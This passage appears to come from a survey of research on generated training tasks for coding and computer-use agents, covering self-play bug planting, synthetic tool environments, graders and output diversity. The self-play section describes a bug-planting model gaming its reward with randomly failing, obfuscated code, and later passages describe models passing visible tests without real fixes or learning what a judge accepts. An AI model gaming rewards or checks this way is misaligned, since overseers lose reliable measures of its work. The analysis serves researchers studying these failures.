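Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used self-play to train CWM-sft, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, for 150 steps. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 52 and 57 more solved tasks. They also trained a baseline from the same starting model, with the same settings and repositories, but gave it issue descriptions (bug reports or requests for changes) and tests that people had written or curated. The self-play model scored higher than this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training.

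The 10.4 and 7.8 points are gains over the starting model, not over the baseline. Wei and colleagues plot the lead over the baseline but don't state it in the text. They put the standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at around 2 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points at any one stage of training could be chance. Staying ahead throughout training is more convincing, but successive versions of a model share much of the same random variation, and the paper reports no repeat of either run.

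The self-play model was at a disadvantage because both tests describe problems in ordinary language, and only the baseline had been trained on such descriptions. The self-play model also spent part of its 150 steps learning to plant bugs, which neither test requires.

But the baseline is a weak substitute for the tasks that suppliers sell. Programmers write issues and the accompanying tests to get software fixed, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that such tests often reject correct solutions. If the baseline's tests had similar flaws, some of the self-play model's lead came from fairer grading, because its prompts showed the tests it had to pass. Surge AI's coding tasks, which have hidden tests that experts wrote to grade solutions, would have been a stronger baseline. The experiment is good evidence that generated tasks can beat tasks collected from programmers' ordinary work,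 but it did not compare them with commissioned tasks.

The baseline also had a fixed set of tasks, while self-play kept producing new ones. To separate these effects, Wei and colleagues trained another model only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the full system, so at least part of the benefit came from planting bugs or from having a steady supply of new ones. A single planted bug may therefore teach a model no more than a real issue does.

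Self-play also used a great deal of human work. People wrote the repositories and the tests that graded the repairs, since the chosen test files had to exist already. The model selected what to break and which tests should reveal it. Its best method used records of mistakes that programmers had made and corrected. Wei and colleagues accept this dependence, arguing that someone who practiced only with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not the knowledge contained in real software.

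Variety in this human material seems to matter. In another run, the researchers used only 23 repositories, all from the same projects as the test tasks. Even with that advantage, the model did no better than one trained on a larger set of unrelated repositories.

The researchers also tried to have the model write issue descriptions for its bugs, but it copied the tests, contradicted itself and kept repeating one pattern. They blame the limited language skills of their model, CWM, and a reward that did not encourage good writing. In 2026 Xiaomi used models to write prompts from finished code changes for its own training, so the failure was probably due more to CWM than to a general limit of generated tasks.

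### How self-play goes astray

AlphaGo Zero could play itself almost indefinitely because the only way to win at Go is to play better. A model that plants bugs for another model to repair can earn high rewards in other ways. Wei and colleagues describe one in which it inserts code that fails at random about three times in four, then scrambles the program so thoroughly that nobody can find the fault. The pass rate stays where the reward is highest, but the repairing model learns nothing. A subtler way is to find one thing the repairing model does badly, such as multiplying long numbers, and keep making the numbers longer. The pass rate again looks ideal, but the repairing model practises only one narrow skill.

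They didn't report either behavior in their own runs, but the runs became unstable when they tried to train further, and the model began to produce gibberish. They advise keeping the bug planter close to its original instructions, giving it varied real code, and stopping long before it masters the game. These limits make self-play a less open-ended source of tasks than the comparison with Go suggests.

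Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, observed a milder problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to plant and repair bugs in short programs, with rewards based only on tests and difficulty. They tested it on 127 other programming tasks with bugs from four sources. Annotators planted some bugs by hand and made others by editing a model's faulty program. The rest came from two models' failed attempts at the tasks.

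Self-play made the model better at repairing bugs from other models. On bugs that people had written or edited, its performance improved early in training and then declined. Many changes will make a test fail, but few resemble mistakes a programmer would make, and the reward did not distinguish those from the rest.

Choi and colleagues corrected the drift with 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources. They gave the bug planter a small bonus for changes that resembled the references and mixed the reference bugs into the repair practice. This raised the average share of bugs repaired from about 29% under ordinary self-play to 36%, a gain of 7.0 percentage points. The gain was 11 points on the models' bugs and 3.4 points on those that people had written or edited.

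About half the reference bugs involved a person, so a few hundred human examples may be enough to keep a generator realistic. However, the test bugs came from the same four sources as the references, which made the test easier. The hand-planted bugs also weren't natural mistakes, because annotators were instructed to break each program in one to four places. A short program also constrains a generator much less than a large repository does, which may be why Self-Play SWE-RL showed no such decline in its 150 steps.

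*Socratic-SWE* (2026) reports a rerun of Self-Play SWE-RL that gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified over three rounds and leveled off early, compared with the 10.4 points originally reported. The paper's own method, which studies the model's past attempts to decide which skills new tasks should practice, gained 7.8 points and reached 50.4%. The rerun doesn't refute the original result, because it used a different setup and researchers have an interest in beating the method they rerun.

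### Fitting tasks to the current model

A valid bug can still be useless for training. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four passed on 3, so 79% of the bugs gave GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. But a second model, the teacher, solved 17 of the 47 failed bugs at least once.

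SWE-growth uses the teacher to make some of these tasks usable. If the student fails every attempt and the teacher succeeds in at least half of its own, the student learns to imitate the teacher's solutions and then tries again. If the student now has mixed results and the teacher still does better, the task is used for reinforcement learning. The model that plants bugs earns a reward when its task is useful for either imitation or reinforcement learning.

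The student was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, and the generator started from 101 real issues that programmers had already resolved. Terminal-Bench played no part in the training.

| Training | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-Play SWE-RL | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-Play SWE-RL with teacher demonstrations | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
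| Teacher demonstrations on 6,805 existing tasks | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| SWE-MeM, with thousands of existing tasks | 31.1% | not reported |

The most careful comparison is between the two self-play methods with a teacher, because both used roughly the same computing budget. Choosing tasks to suit the student added 1.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.5 on Terminal-Bench, but repeated tests of the same model varied by 1 to 2 points. The training runs were also tiny, with one round using 36 demonstration records and nine groups of mixed attempts, enough for 14 updates. Liang and colleagues repeated the tests three times but don't report repeating the training, so another run might give a different margin.

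The last row is more relevant to human data. SWE-MeM drew its training problems from large collections of software issues, using 5,867 problems for demonstrations and 2,194 for reinforcement learning. SWE-growth started from 101 issues and scored 0.6 points higher, effectively a tie. SWE-MeM also teaches a model to manage its memory during long tasks, so the data isn't the only difference. Even so, a generator seems to need only a small number of real issues to produce useful training data. Raising the number of starting issues from 101 to 1,000 lifted the best SWE-Bench Pro score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, while the Terminal-Bench score fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

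A laboratory training its strongest model may have no better model to use as a teacher. Liang and colleagues tried a teacher that was slightly weaker than the student overall but could solve some tasks that the student couldn't. Of 688 test tasks, the student solved 195 before training and 208 after, while the teacher solved 192. A gain of 13 tasks is within ordinary variation, but it suggests that Foody's exception for tasks that a stronger model writes for a weaker one may be too narrow.

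Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, adjust difficulty without a teacher. They start with 100 command-line tasks and measure the current model's pass rate on each. A program then selects whether to make the task harder, easier or just different, and whether to keep the same skills or move to neighboring ones. They assume that a harder version with the same skills will lower the pass rate by 25 points and an easier one will raise it by 25, and the program picks the change expected to bring the pass rate closest to 50%. A model rewrites the prompt, files, reference solution, tests and environment together. The new task enters training only if its reference solution passes its tests.

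One seed task, which the model always solved, was to merge three lists of contacts. The rewritten version added exact rules for sorting, missing values and punctuation. Another seed, which the model never solved, involved setting up a service that monitors the logs of a running program. The easier version supplied prepared log files and required only the analysis. It still tested reasoning about logs, but it left out the live systems that had made the task resemble an administrator's work. Raising the pass rate can therefore remove some of the realism that suppliers say buyers need.

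Wu and colleagues compared this method with three fixed recipes for rewriting tasks. They generated 100 environments with each method and trained the same 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 on each set.

| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Close variants of each seed | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
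| New tasks in the same field | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Harder or broader versions | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

The gain depended on how the seeds were rewritten. On the core test, close variants added 3.2 points, harder or broader versions added 6.8, and Envs-FORGE added 9.2. Its lead over the best fixed recipe was between 1.3 and 2.4 points, depending on the test. The results have no error bars, and on a test with about 90 tasks, 2 points is about two tasks. Nobody trained a model on the 100 seeds themselves, so it's unclear whether the rewritten tasks taught more than the originals.

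Envs-FORGE used about 28,800 tokens for each accepted environment, including failed tries, while a single attempt at a task in Xiaomi's training run averaged at least 110,000. Generating a task can thus take fewer tokens than one attempt at it, and the attempts use most of the tokens overall. This supports the premise of Erdil and colleagues that laboratories should worry about computing time wasted on poor tasks, though the remedy here was a better generator rather than a human author.

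These results are compatible with the finding that difficulty feedback barely helped Self-Play SWE-RL, where the bug planter had to use a noisy score to learn what makes a task hard. In SWE-growth and Envs-FORGE, a program uses measured pass rates to select or alter tasks directly.

### What passing tests leaves out

Tests check what a program does, and two repairs that do the same thing can differ greatly in quality. For example, one attempt might correct a function shared by five parts of a program, while another pastes the same correction into all five. Both pass, but the next programmer to change that behavior will have to find five places in the second version instead of one. With pass-or-fail scores, GRPO gives both attempts the same weight, so training does not favor the tidier solution.

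Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, cover only some of what software engineers do. A large project can take months and involve thousands of interdependent decisions, and tests alone can't show whether those decisions were good. Because the repairing model is given all its tests, it might also learn to satisfy those particular tests instead of fixing the fault. The researchers saw no sign of this, but they suggest keeping some tests hidden in future. Liang and colleagues warn that a repair can pass its tests and still be wrong or insecure, and say people should review repairs before using them.

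Human-written issues don't solve this problem when tests are the only grader. The baseline in the Self-Play SWE-RL experiment also learned from pass-or-fail results. The benchmarks in these experiments score whether code works, so they would not show whether training on generated tasks had made a model's code harder to maintain. Xiaomi's separate scores for code quality are one way to cover what the tests miss, and developers can use them with both human-written and generated tasks.

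Planting bugs introduces its own bias. A model that restores a deleted function fits it into a structure people have already designed, so it gets little practice in choosing one. Wei and colleagues write that their method does not yet produce tasks such as major version migrations or building new software from scratch.

The validity checks also exclude some tasks about design. The instructions for searching a project's history suggest undoing past refactorings, changes that reorganize code without altering what it does. Undoing one can make the code harder to maintain, but no test fails, so the checker doesn't accept it as a bug. Generating tasks that train this kind of work would require a grader that can recognize good structure. If the grader is a model judge with a rubric, someone still has to decide what the rubric should reward.

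## Training experiments on generated tool-use and computer-use environments

Self-Play SWE-RL and similar systems start from programs that people have written and tested. Agents that book travel or manage customer accounts also need somewhere to practice, but few companies would let a model make thousands of trial bookings in their live systems. A generator for these agents therefore has to create the environment as well as the task, and there is no existing, tested version to show that the task can be solved.

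### From a website's name to a working environment

Agent World Model needs very little from people. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it generate 1,000 environments in five steps:

1. GPT-5 expands the names into short descriptions of apps and websites, such as an online shop. Filters drop near-duplicates and sites that mainly display text, since a task should change something.
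2. It writes ten tasks for each description, including details such as product numbers.
3. It designs a database to suit the tasks and adds sample records, so that a task about moving a booking, for instance, has a booking to move.
4. It lists the tools an agent will need, then writes the Python code behind them. The agent can read or change the database only through these tools.
5. It writes checking code for each task, which compares the database before and after an attempt.

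A program runs each piece of code as GPT-5 produces it. If the code crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and can try up to five times to fix the code. The finished environments average 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 of them costs about $57, or roughly 6 cents per task. They average 129 records each, while CoreCraft, Surge AI's expert-designed shop, has more than 2,500, so an agent that practices in them will rarely face a search that returns too many results.

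*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a generator designed to produce difficult tasks. An agent receives a category, such as trip planning, and fills a database with real data from the internet. It writes a set of tools, a simple task, a program that solves the task and another that checks the solution. The solving program can use only the tools, so it can't read the answer directly from the database. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises the solution or the checker. It then makes the task harder step by step and adds tools when the existing ones no longer suffice.

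One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's budget depends on the price of the hotel. If the room costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must stay under 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that fits means searching a huge number of combinations, but a program can check a proposed plan with a few comparisons.

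Because checking is much easier than solving, a model can generate tasks that it usually fails. DeepSeek tested several models on 50 randomly chosen tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which generated them, solved 12% on the first try, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34%, Gemini 3 Pro 51% and GPT-5 62%. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error on GPT-5's score is about 13 points either way. Even so, the generator clearly didn't have to be stronger than the models attempting the tasks, so Foody's view that generated tasks work only when a stronger model writes for a weaker one doesn't hold for this kind of task. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, and GPT-5 solved 82% when it had four tries, so a laboratory would need harder tasks today.

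*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, adds a simulated user who can change the work while the agent is doing it. Its 64,888 generated environments cover 14 kinds of personal and professional work. Some tasks start from a list of skills and situations, and others from existing material such as financial reports, legal documents or code repositories. The simulated user has a private goal, knows only what such a person would know, and can edit the shared files. For example, after reading a first analysis, the user may replace the table it was based on, and the agent has to notice and redo the work. This partly answers Foody's complaint that tests leave out dealing with other people, although the simulated user is also a model.

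### Reinforcement learning on generated tasks alone

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on 3,315 tasks from 526 of their environments. None of these tasks came from the three tests below. BFCL measures whether a model calls tools correctly, τ²-Bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real online services.

| Test | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
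|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, version 3 | 54.9% → 64.5% | 53.8% → 65.9% | 61.3% → 70.2% |
| τ²-Bench | 15.8% → 22.6% | 26.4% → 33.5% | 36.7% → 39.0% |
| MCP-Universe | 6.2% → 6.7% | 6.7% → 11.2% | 8.4% → 12.3% |

All nine scores rose, even though the training tasks involved no conversation, which τ²-Bench depends on. On the retail part of τ²-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.8 points, close to the 7.4 that GLM 4.6 gained from CoreCraft. GLM 4.6 is far larger and started with twice the score, so its remaining mistakes were probably harder to correct, and the similar gains don't show that the two sets of tasks are equally good.

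The gains came mostly on easy tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.6% to 80.3% on the BFCL tasks that need the fewest tool calls, but only from 43.9% to 45.0% on those that need the most. The difference was smaller on τ²-Bench, where scores rose 9.3 points on the simplest tasks and 4.5 on the hardest. The generated environments seem to have taught the models more about using tools correctly than about planning long tasks, and the suppliers say long, complex tasks are the ones that need human authors.

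Training on only 10 environments made the 4-billion-parameter model much worse, probably because it overfit to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. Generated environments cost 57 cents each, so a developer can keep adding more, whereas making them by hand would be very expensive.

Running the environments with real code also mattered. Wang and colleagues trained another set of models on the same tasks and tools, but had GPT-5 generate each tool's response instead of running a program. These models did worse in all nine comparisons, and the 8-billion-parameter one scored lower on BFCL than it had before training. Unlike a database, a model simulating a shop can lose track of an order it has just accepted.

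The gains depended on how much history the models saw, as well as on the environments. During training, each model saw only the last three turns of its own work, the same limit as in the tests. When trained on its full history instead, the smallest model scored 55.4% on BFCL and 15.9% on τ²-Bench, almost exactly what it had scored before any training.

DeepSeek took a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and trained it only on the generated planning and tool-use tasks. It improved substantially on τ²-Bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, another test of tool use. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning covered only code and search, did not improve on the same tests. The report plots the gains but doesn't state their size.

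The coding tasks came from real problems and repairs on GitHub, so human-made tasks that differed from tool use improved it less than generated tasks that resembled it. But models had written the search questions, so the training that failed to transfer included both human-made and generated tasks. The experiment shows that a laboratory should cover the kinds of work it cares about, but not whether people or models should write the tasks. DeepSeek combined sources in its full training set. Of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks, only 4,417, or 5%, had both a generated prompt and a generated environment, while nearly 25,000 were coding tasks taken from GitHub.

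### Buggy environments and wrong graders

A generated environment can run without crashing and still have bugs. Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 of their environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Human reviewers traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code failed to handle, such as an empty field, and 14% to actions that broke the database's own rules. Most bugs affected only a few tools, but the two models judged that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete. For EnvScaler, another environment generator, the figures were 57.1% and 46.8%.

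If every attempt at an impossible task scores zero, the group has no effect on GRPO training, and the developer wastes only computing time. But Agent World Model gives 0.1 for partial completion, so attempts at an impossible task can get different scores, and training then favors whichever attempt looked closest to finished.

Blocked tasks also make a set look harder than it is. Each of the three Qwen3 models never solved 24% to 28% of its training tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but if about an eighth of the tasks are blocked, they could account for roughly half of the unsolved tasks. DeepSeek dealt with this by making 100 attempts at each task and keeping only those its model solved at least once. The filter takes a lot of compute and also discards some good tasks, since a model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing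 all 100 attempts. It also doesn't catch checkers that accept wrong answers.

Inaccurate graders hurt training more than buggy tools did. Wang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times in the same environments, changing only the grader. With the generated checking code alone, its BFCL score rose by 0.7 points and its τ²-Bench score fell by 0.9. With a model judge that read the record of the attempt but didn't see the database, the scores fell by 3.0 and 0.2. With a judge that read both the record and the checking code's output, they rose by 9.6 and 6.7. The larger models also did best with this combined grader.

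The two graders fail in different ways. Code that checks the result can reject good work if a tool times out or saves only part of a change. A judge that sees only the agent's side can accept a booking that never went through. Using both costs about $1.80 for the 1,024 attempts in a training step. The judge was fairly consistent. When GPT-5.1 graded the same 100 attempts five times, its verdict changed on only 9.2% of them. This doesn't show that its verdicts were accurate, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

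Zou and colleagues try to catch faulty graders before training starts. One agent builds the environment, a second writes the grader in a separate workspace, and a third runs everything and sends each fault back to the agent responsible. Before release, the grader must give the right verdict on finished work, incomplete work, malformed work and an untouched workspace. Surge AI's researchers do a similar test when they edit an answer and check that the judge's verdict changes. All three agents are language models, so they may overlook the same unstated requirement, and a grader that omits it will still pass all four tests.

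The reward in *Cowork-Gym* is also stricter than an ordinary average. One score comes from code that checks the agent's work, and another comes from a model judge. Each score is raised to a power that sets its weight, and the results are multiplied. With equal weights, a perfect score from the code and 0.25 from the judge give √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, whereas an average would give 0.63. If either score is zero, the reward is zero, so an agent gets nothing for a well-written report that it never saved in the required file.

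At Microsoft, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built the website copies for *Fara-1.5* by first recording people using the real sites. A coding agent turned each recording into a working copy with its own database. People found dead buttons, missing features and data that changed inconsistently in the first versions, and usually needed three to five rounds of feedback to get them fixed. This took much more human work than Agent World Model, and the main set has only six sites, which cover email, calendars, video streaming, machine-learning experiments, a marketplace and scheduling. *Fara-1.5* argues that a few deep environments with coherent data are more useful than many shallow ones. Agent World Model's results improved as the number of environments grew from 10 to 526, which suggests that having more environments also helps. Neither project compared the two approaches at the same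 cost.

### Learning by imitating a stronger model

A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce successful attempts, often made by a stronger model, so the result depends on that stronger model as well as on the tasks. *Fara-1.5* used only imitation. GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and model judges kept the attempts in which it reached the right result, wasted few steps, and asked the user before taking any irreversible action the user had not already approved. *Fara-1.5* then trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on those attempts.

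The 9-billion-parameter model solved 63.4% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which cover 136 popular live websites. Its predecessor, Fara-7B, solved 34.1%, and GPT-5.4 solved 83.4%. These results are weak evidence about generated environments, because attempts on live websites made up 60% of the training examples and attempts on the copies only about 13%. The new model also started from a different base model than Fara-7B.

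A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of training on the copies. Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four more websites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub), trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GPT-5.4's attempts on those copies, and tested it on the live sites.

| Training | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little data from unrelated sites | 87.5% | 68.8% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
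| The same, plus attempts on the copies | 92.5% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 85.4% | 83.4% |
| The full *Fara-1.5* training set | 96.7% | 85.4% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 89.8% |

Training on the copies improved results on every live site, even though the live sites had advertisements, delays and layouts that the copies lacked. But the model in the second row was also trained on more examples in total. A fairer control would be a model trained on the same number of attempts from unrelated sites, which would separate the effect of learning these four sites from that of general practice in using a browser.

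Unlike a live site, a copy also lets an agent send an email, pay for a purchase or delete a file without consequences, and lets a program check the database to see what the agent did. During training, the *Fara-1.5* team barred GPT-5.4 from taking such actions on real websites.

*Cowork-Gym* trained models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues recorded 77,729 attempts in their environments, of which only 24,732 passed their checks, and used 17,312 of those for the imitation stage. They then ran reinforcement learning in 2,873 environments, about 4% of the total. The average score on six outside tests of agent work rose from 36.3 to 44.9 out of 100 for the 9-billion-parameter model, from 54.8 to 61.2 for the 27-billion-parameter model, and from 52.5 to 56.7 for a 35-billion-parameter model. Of the 18 individual scores, 17 went up.

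Those results combine both stages, so they don't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. However, they show that the gains aren't limited to one piece of software. In an earlier comparison, training the 9-billion-parameter model on attempts recorded with two agent programs raised its pass rate with a third, Hermes Agent, from 15.5% to 24.5%.

The simulated user seems to have helped a little. Adding sessions in which the user intervened raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score on ClawMark, a test where circumstances change during the work, from 69.3 to 72.5. On the multi-turn part of ClawEval, the average score rose slightly, but the pass rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%. Imitation also lowered performance outside agent work. A second model started from the untrained version and learned from the predictions of an imitation-trained teacher while making its own attempts. On the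 science questions of GPQA Diamond, this second model scored close to the untrained version, and the teacher scored 4.5 points lower than the second model.

### Better on generated tests, worse on real software

Developers often test a model on new tasks from the same generator that produced its training tasks. In *MintAct*, Gao, Tian and colleagues at Apple (2026) also tested their model on real software, and the two kinds of test sometimes gave conflicting results. They had coding agents build imitations of phone and computer operating systems that run in a web browser, then adapt copies of them for practicing particular skills, such as filling in forms or setting reminders. This produced 3,348 environments with about 16,300 tasks.

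The generated tests in the table below cover skills that the researchers kept out of training. AndroidWorld and OSWorld are outside tests that run on real phone and desktop software, and iOSWorld tests iPhone app use. "Imitation" means that the model first learned from stronger models' attempts, mainly in real software and on websites. All rows use the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Generated phone test | AndroidWorld | Generated desktop test | OSWorld | iOSWorld |
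|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 47.6% | 39.3% | 33.9% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in generated systems | 45.6% | 60.3% | 67.9% | 38.6% | 18.8% |
| Imitation | 43.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Imitation, then generated systems | 51.9% | 59.8% | 66.4% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitation, then real software | 43.8% | 66.7% | 56.4% | 48.3% | 24.8% |

Training on the generated systems raised the scores of a model without earlier training by 12.7 points on AndroidWorld and 4.7 points on OSWorld. But its score on the generated desktop test rose by 28.6 points, about six times the gain on OSWorld.

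For the model that had already learned by imitation, the same training raised scores on the generated tests by 8.8 and 16.4 points but lowered them by 4.0 on AndroidWorld and 3.2 on OSWorld. Losses of that size could partly be chance, but a team that looked only at the generated tests would have called the training a success. The same judge scored the training and the generated tests, so the model may have learned what that judge accepts. The generated tests also share their basic phone and desktop designs with the training environments, so a model can score higher on them by knowing details that no real device has.

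Gao and colleagues conclude that generated environments help most where a model has seen little real data. The iPhone results fit this conclusion, since the imitation stage contained no real iPhone data and training in the generated systems then added 9.5 points. Even on the iPhone, reinforcement learning in real Android and desktop software added slightly more, 12.0 points.

The last row of the table supports training in real software rather than training on human-written tasks, since models wrote most of the tasks in the real systems too. For the desktop, the researchers started with a small set of human-designed tasks, let an agent attempt them, and had another model propose new tasks based on those attempts. Training in the real systems also had an advantage because it used the same AndroidWorld and OSWorld software as the tests.

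Training in generated websites helped much more than training in generated phones and desktops. In another *MintAct* experiment, reinforcement learning on about 10,000 tasks in generated websites raised the imitation-trained model's score from 30.0% to 39.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. One likely reason is that generated websites are made of the same kind of code as real ones, whereas generated phones only look like real phones. The imitation stage had also raised the model's web score by only 3.5 points, so the model still had more to learn about using websites.

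The gap between Microsoft's old and new models is similarly wide on generated tests. On new tasks in the six copied sites, Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web, scored 18.8%. The new 9-billion-parameter model scored 71.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 79.4%. It led Fara-7B by 53 points on these tasks, compared with 29 points on Online-Mind2Web. Part of its lead comes from familiarity with the six sites, because it had trained on them.

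Research on written questions agrees with the *MintAct* results. A March 2026 study looked at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several facts to reach an answer. Training on generated data carried over to real questions, but real data from the target domain worked better. Generated data is therefore a weaker substitute when a laboratory knows which domain it wants to improve and can get real examples from it. But it can cover domains where real examples are scarce, private or too risky to practice on.

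### What people still supplied

None of these systems did without human input, but most of it was something other than finished tasks.

| System | Real material | Examples and review by people | Work done by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model, by Wang and colleagues | Names of 100 websites | None in the standard process | GPT-5 built the environments and judged attempts |
| General tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Data from the internet | None described | DeepSeek's own model built, solved and filtered the tasks |
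| Site copies by Awadallah and colleagues | Recordings of people using the sites | Example tasks, and three to five rounds of review | A coding agent built the sites, and GPT-5.4 supplied the attempts to imitate |
| Phone and desktop imitations by Gao and colleagues | Recordings of phone and computer use | Review of the basic systems | Coding agents built the environments and tasks, and a model judged attempts |
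| *Cowork-Gym*, by Zou and colleagues | Reports, legal documents and code, for some tasks | None described | Agents built the environments and graders and played the user |

The table understates the human contribution to Agent World Model, because GPT-5's information about what an online shop or a booking system contains came from what people wrote and built. The system shows that a developer with a strong model can train much smaller ones without commissioning tasks. DeepSeek's result is more relevant to a frontier laboratory, which has no stronger model to use. In that work, a model generated tasks that it usually failed, and a related model improved by training on them.

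All five projects also relied on outside tests to find out whether the training had worked. *MintAct* shows why such tests are needed, because its generated tests made the better-trained model look worse. A laboratory that generated all its training tasks would therefore still have a reason to pay people for tests.

Starting from more human input doesn't always produce broader skills. AutoForge, another generator, starts from the documentation of real tools, and EnvScaler starts from existing sets of tasks. Wang and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with one of the same size trained on EnvScaler's environments. EnvScaler's model did better on τ²-Bench (39.4% against 33.5%), but it scored 36.8% on BFCL, 17 points below the untrained model. They suspect that EnvScaler's starting tasks resembled those in τ²-Bench. If so, the human examples made the training more effective for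 similar tasks but worse for others.

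## Creative work and the variety of generated material

Suppliers of human data often use creative work as their example, because no program can check whether a story is good. They claim that models keep producing the same few ideas, that models write worse than skilled people, and that no automatic grader can recognize good writing. Researchers have tested all three claims, with mixed results.

### How often models repeat themselves

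Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. A laboratory that uses several models as generators therefore gains less variety than it might hope.

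These scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers do repeat, but less than the original scores suggested.

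Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about 12 topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so newer models had not solved the problem. A river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors about time, one of the least varied topics. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might be no more varied. The researchers collected answers from online workers to check, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

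Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) include human answers for comparison in *NoveltyBench*. They count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count. They collected ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 models and trained a classifier to judge which answers were different. The classifier agreed with people on 79% of test pairs. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. The small Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74, but many were poor, and it scored below GPT-4o on a measure that combines variety with quality.

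Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most of the models, even though the researchers all worked or studied at the same institution. One prompt asked for a name for a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. Five of GPT-4o's answers were Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The eight researchers suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

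### Getting more variety from the same model

A model that repeats itself across separate requests may still be able to produce other ideas. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models produced roughly as much variety as humans. Telling the models to give novel answers helped only slightly. In Schaeffer and colleagues' trials, asking for unexpected imagery reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

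A task generator can use the successful method by listing the tasks it has already written. But the human comparison covered only eight answers per prompt, and a laboratory may want thousands of tasks.

In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety partly to the human preferences used in training, because annotators systematically favor familiar text. If this is right, buying more human judgments of the usual kind could make models more repetitive.

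*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents verbalized sampling as a way to collect data for reinforcement learning. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, verbalized sampling covered 84% of the range of answers and the simple request covered 90%. With the instructions in the system prompt, the two were almost equal, at 69% and 68%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for many answers at once, with the probabilities adding little.

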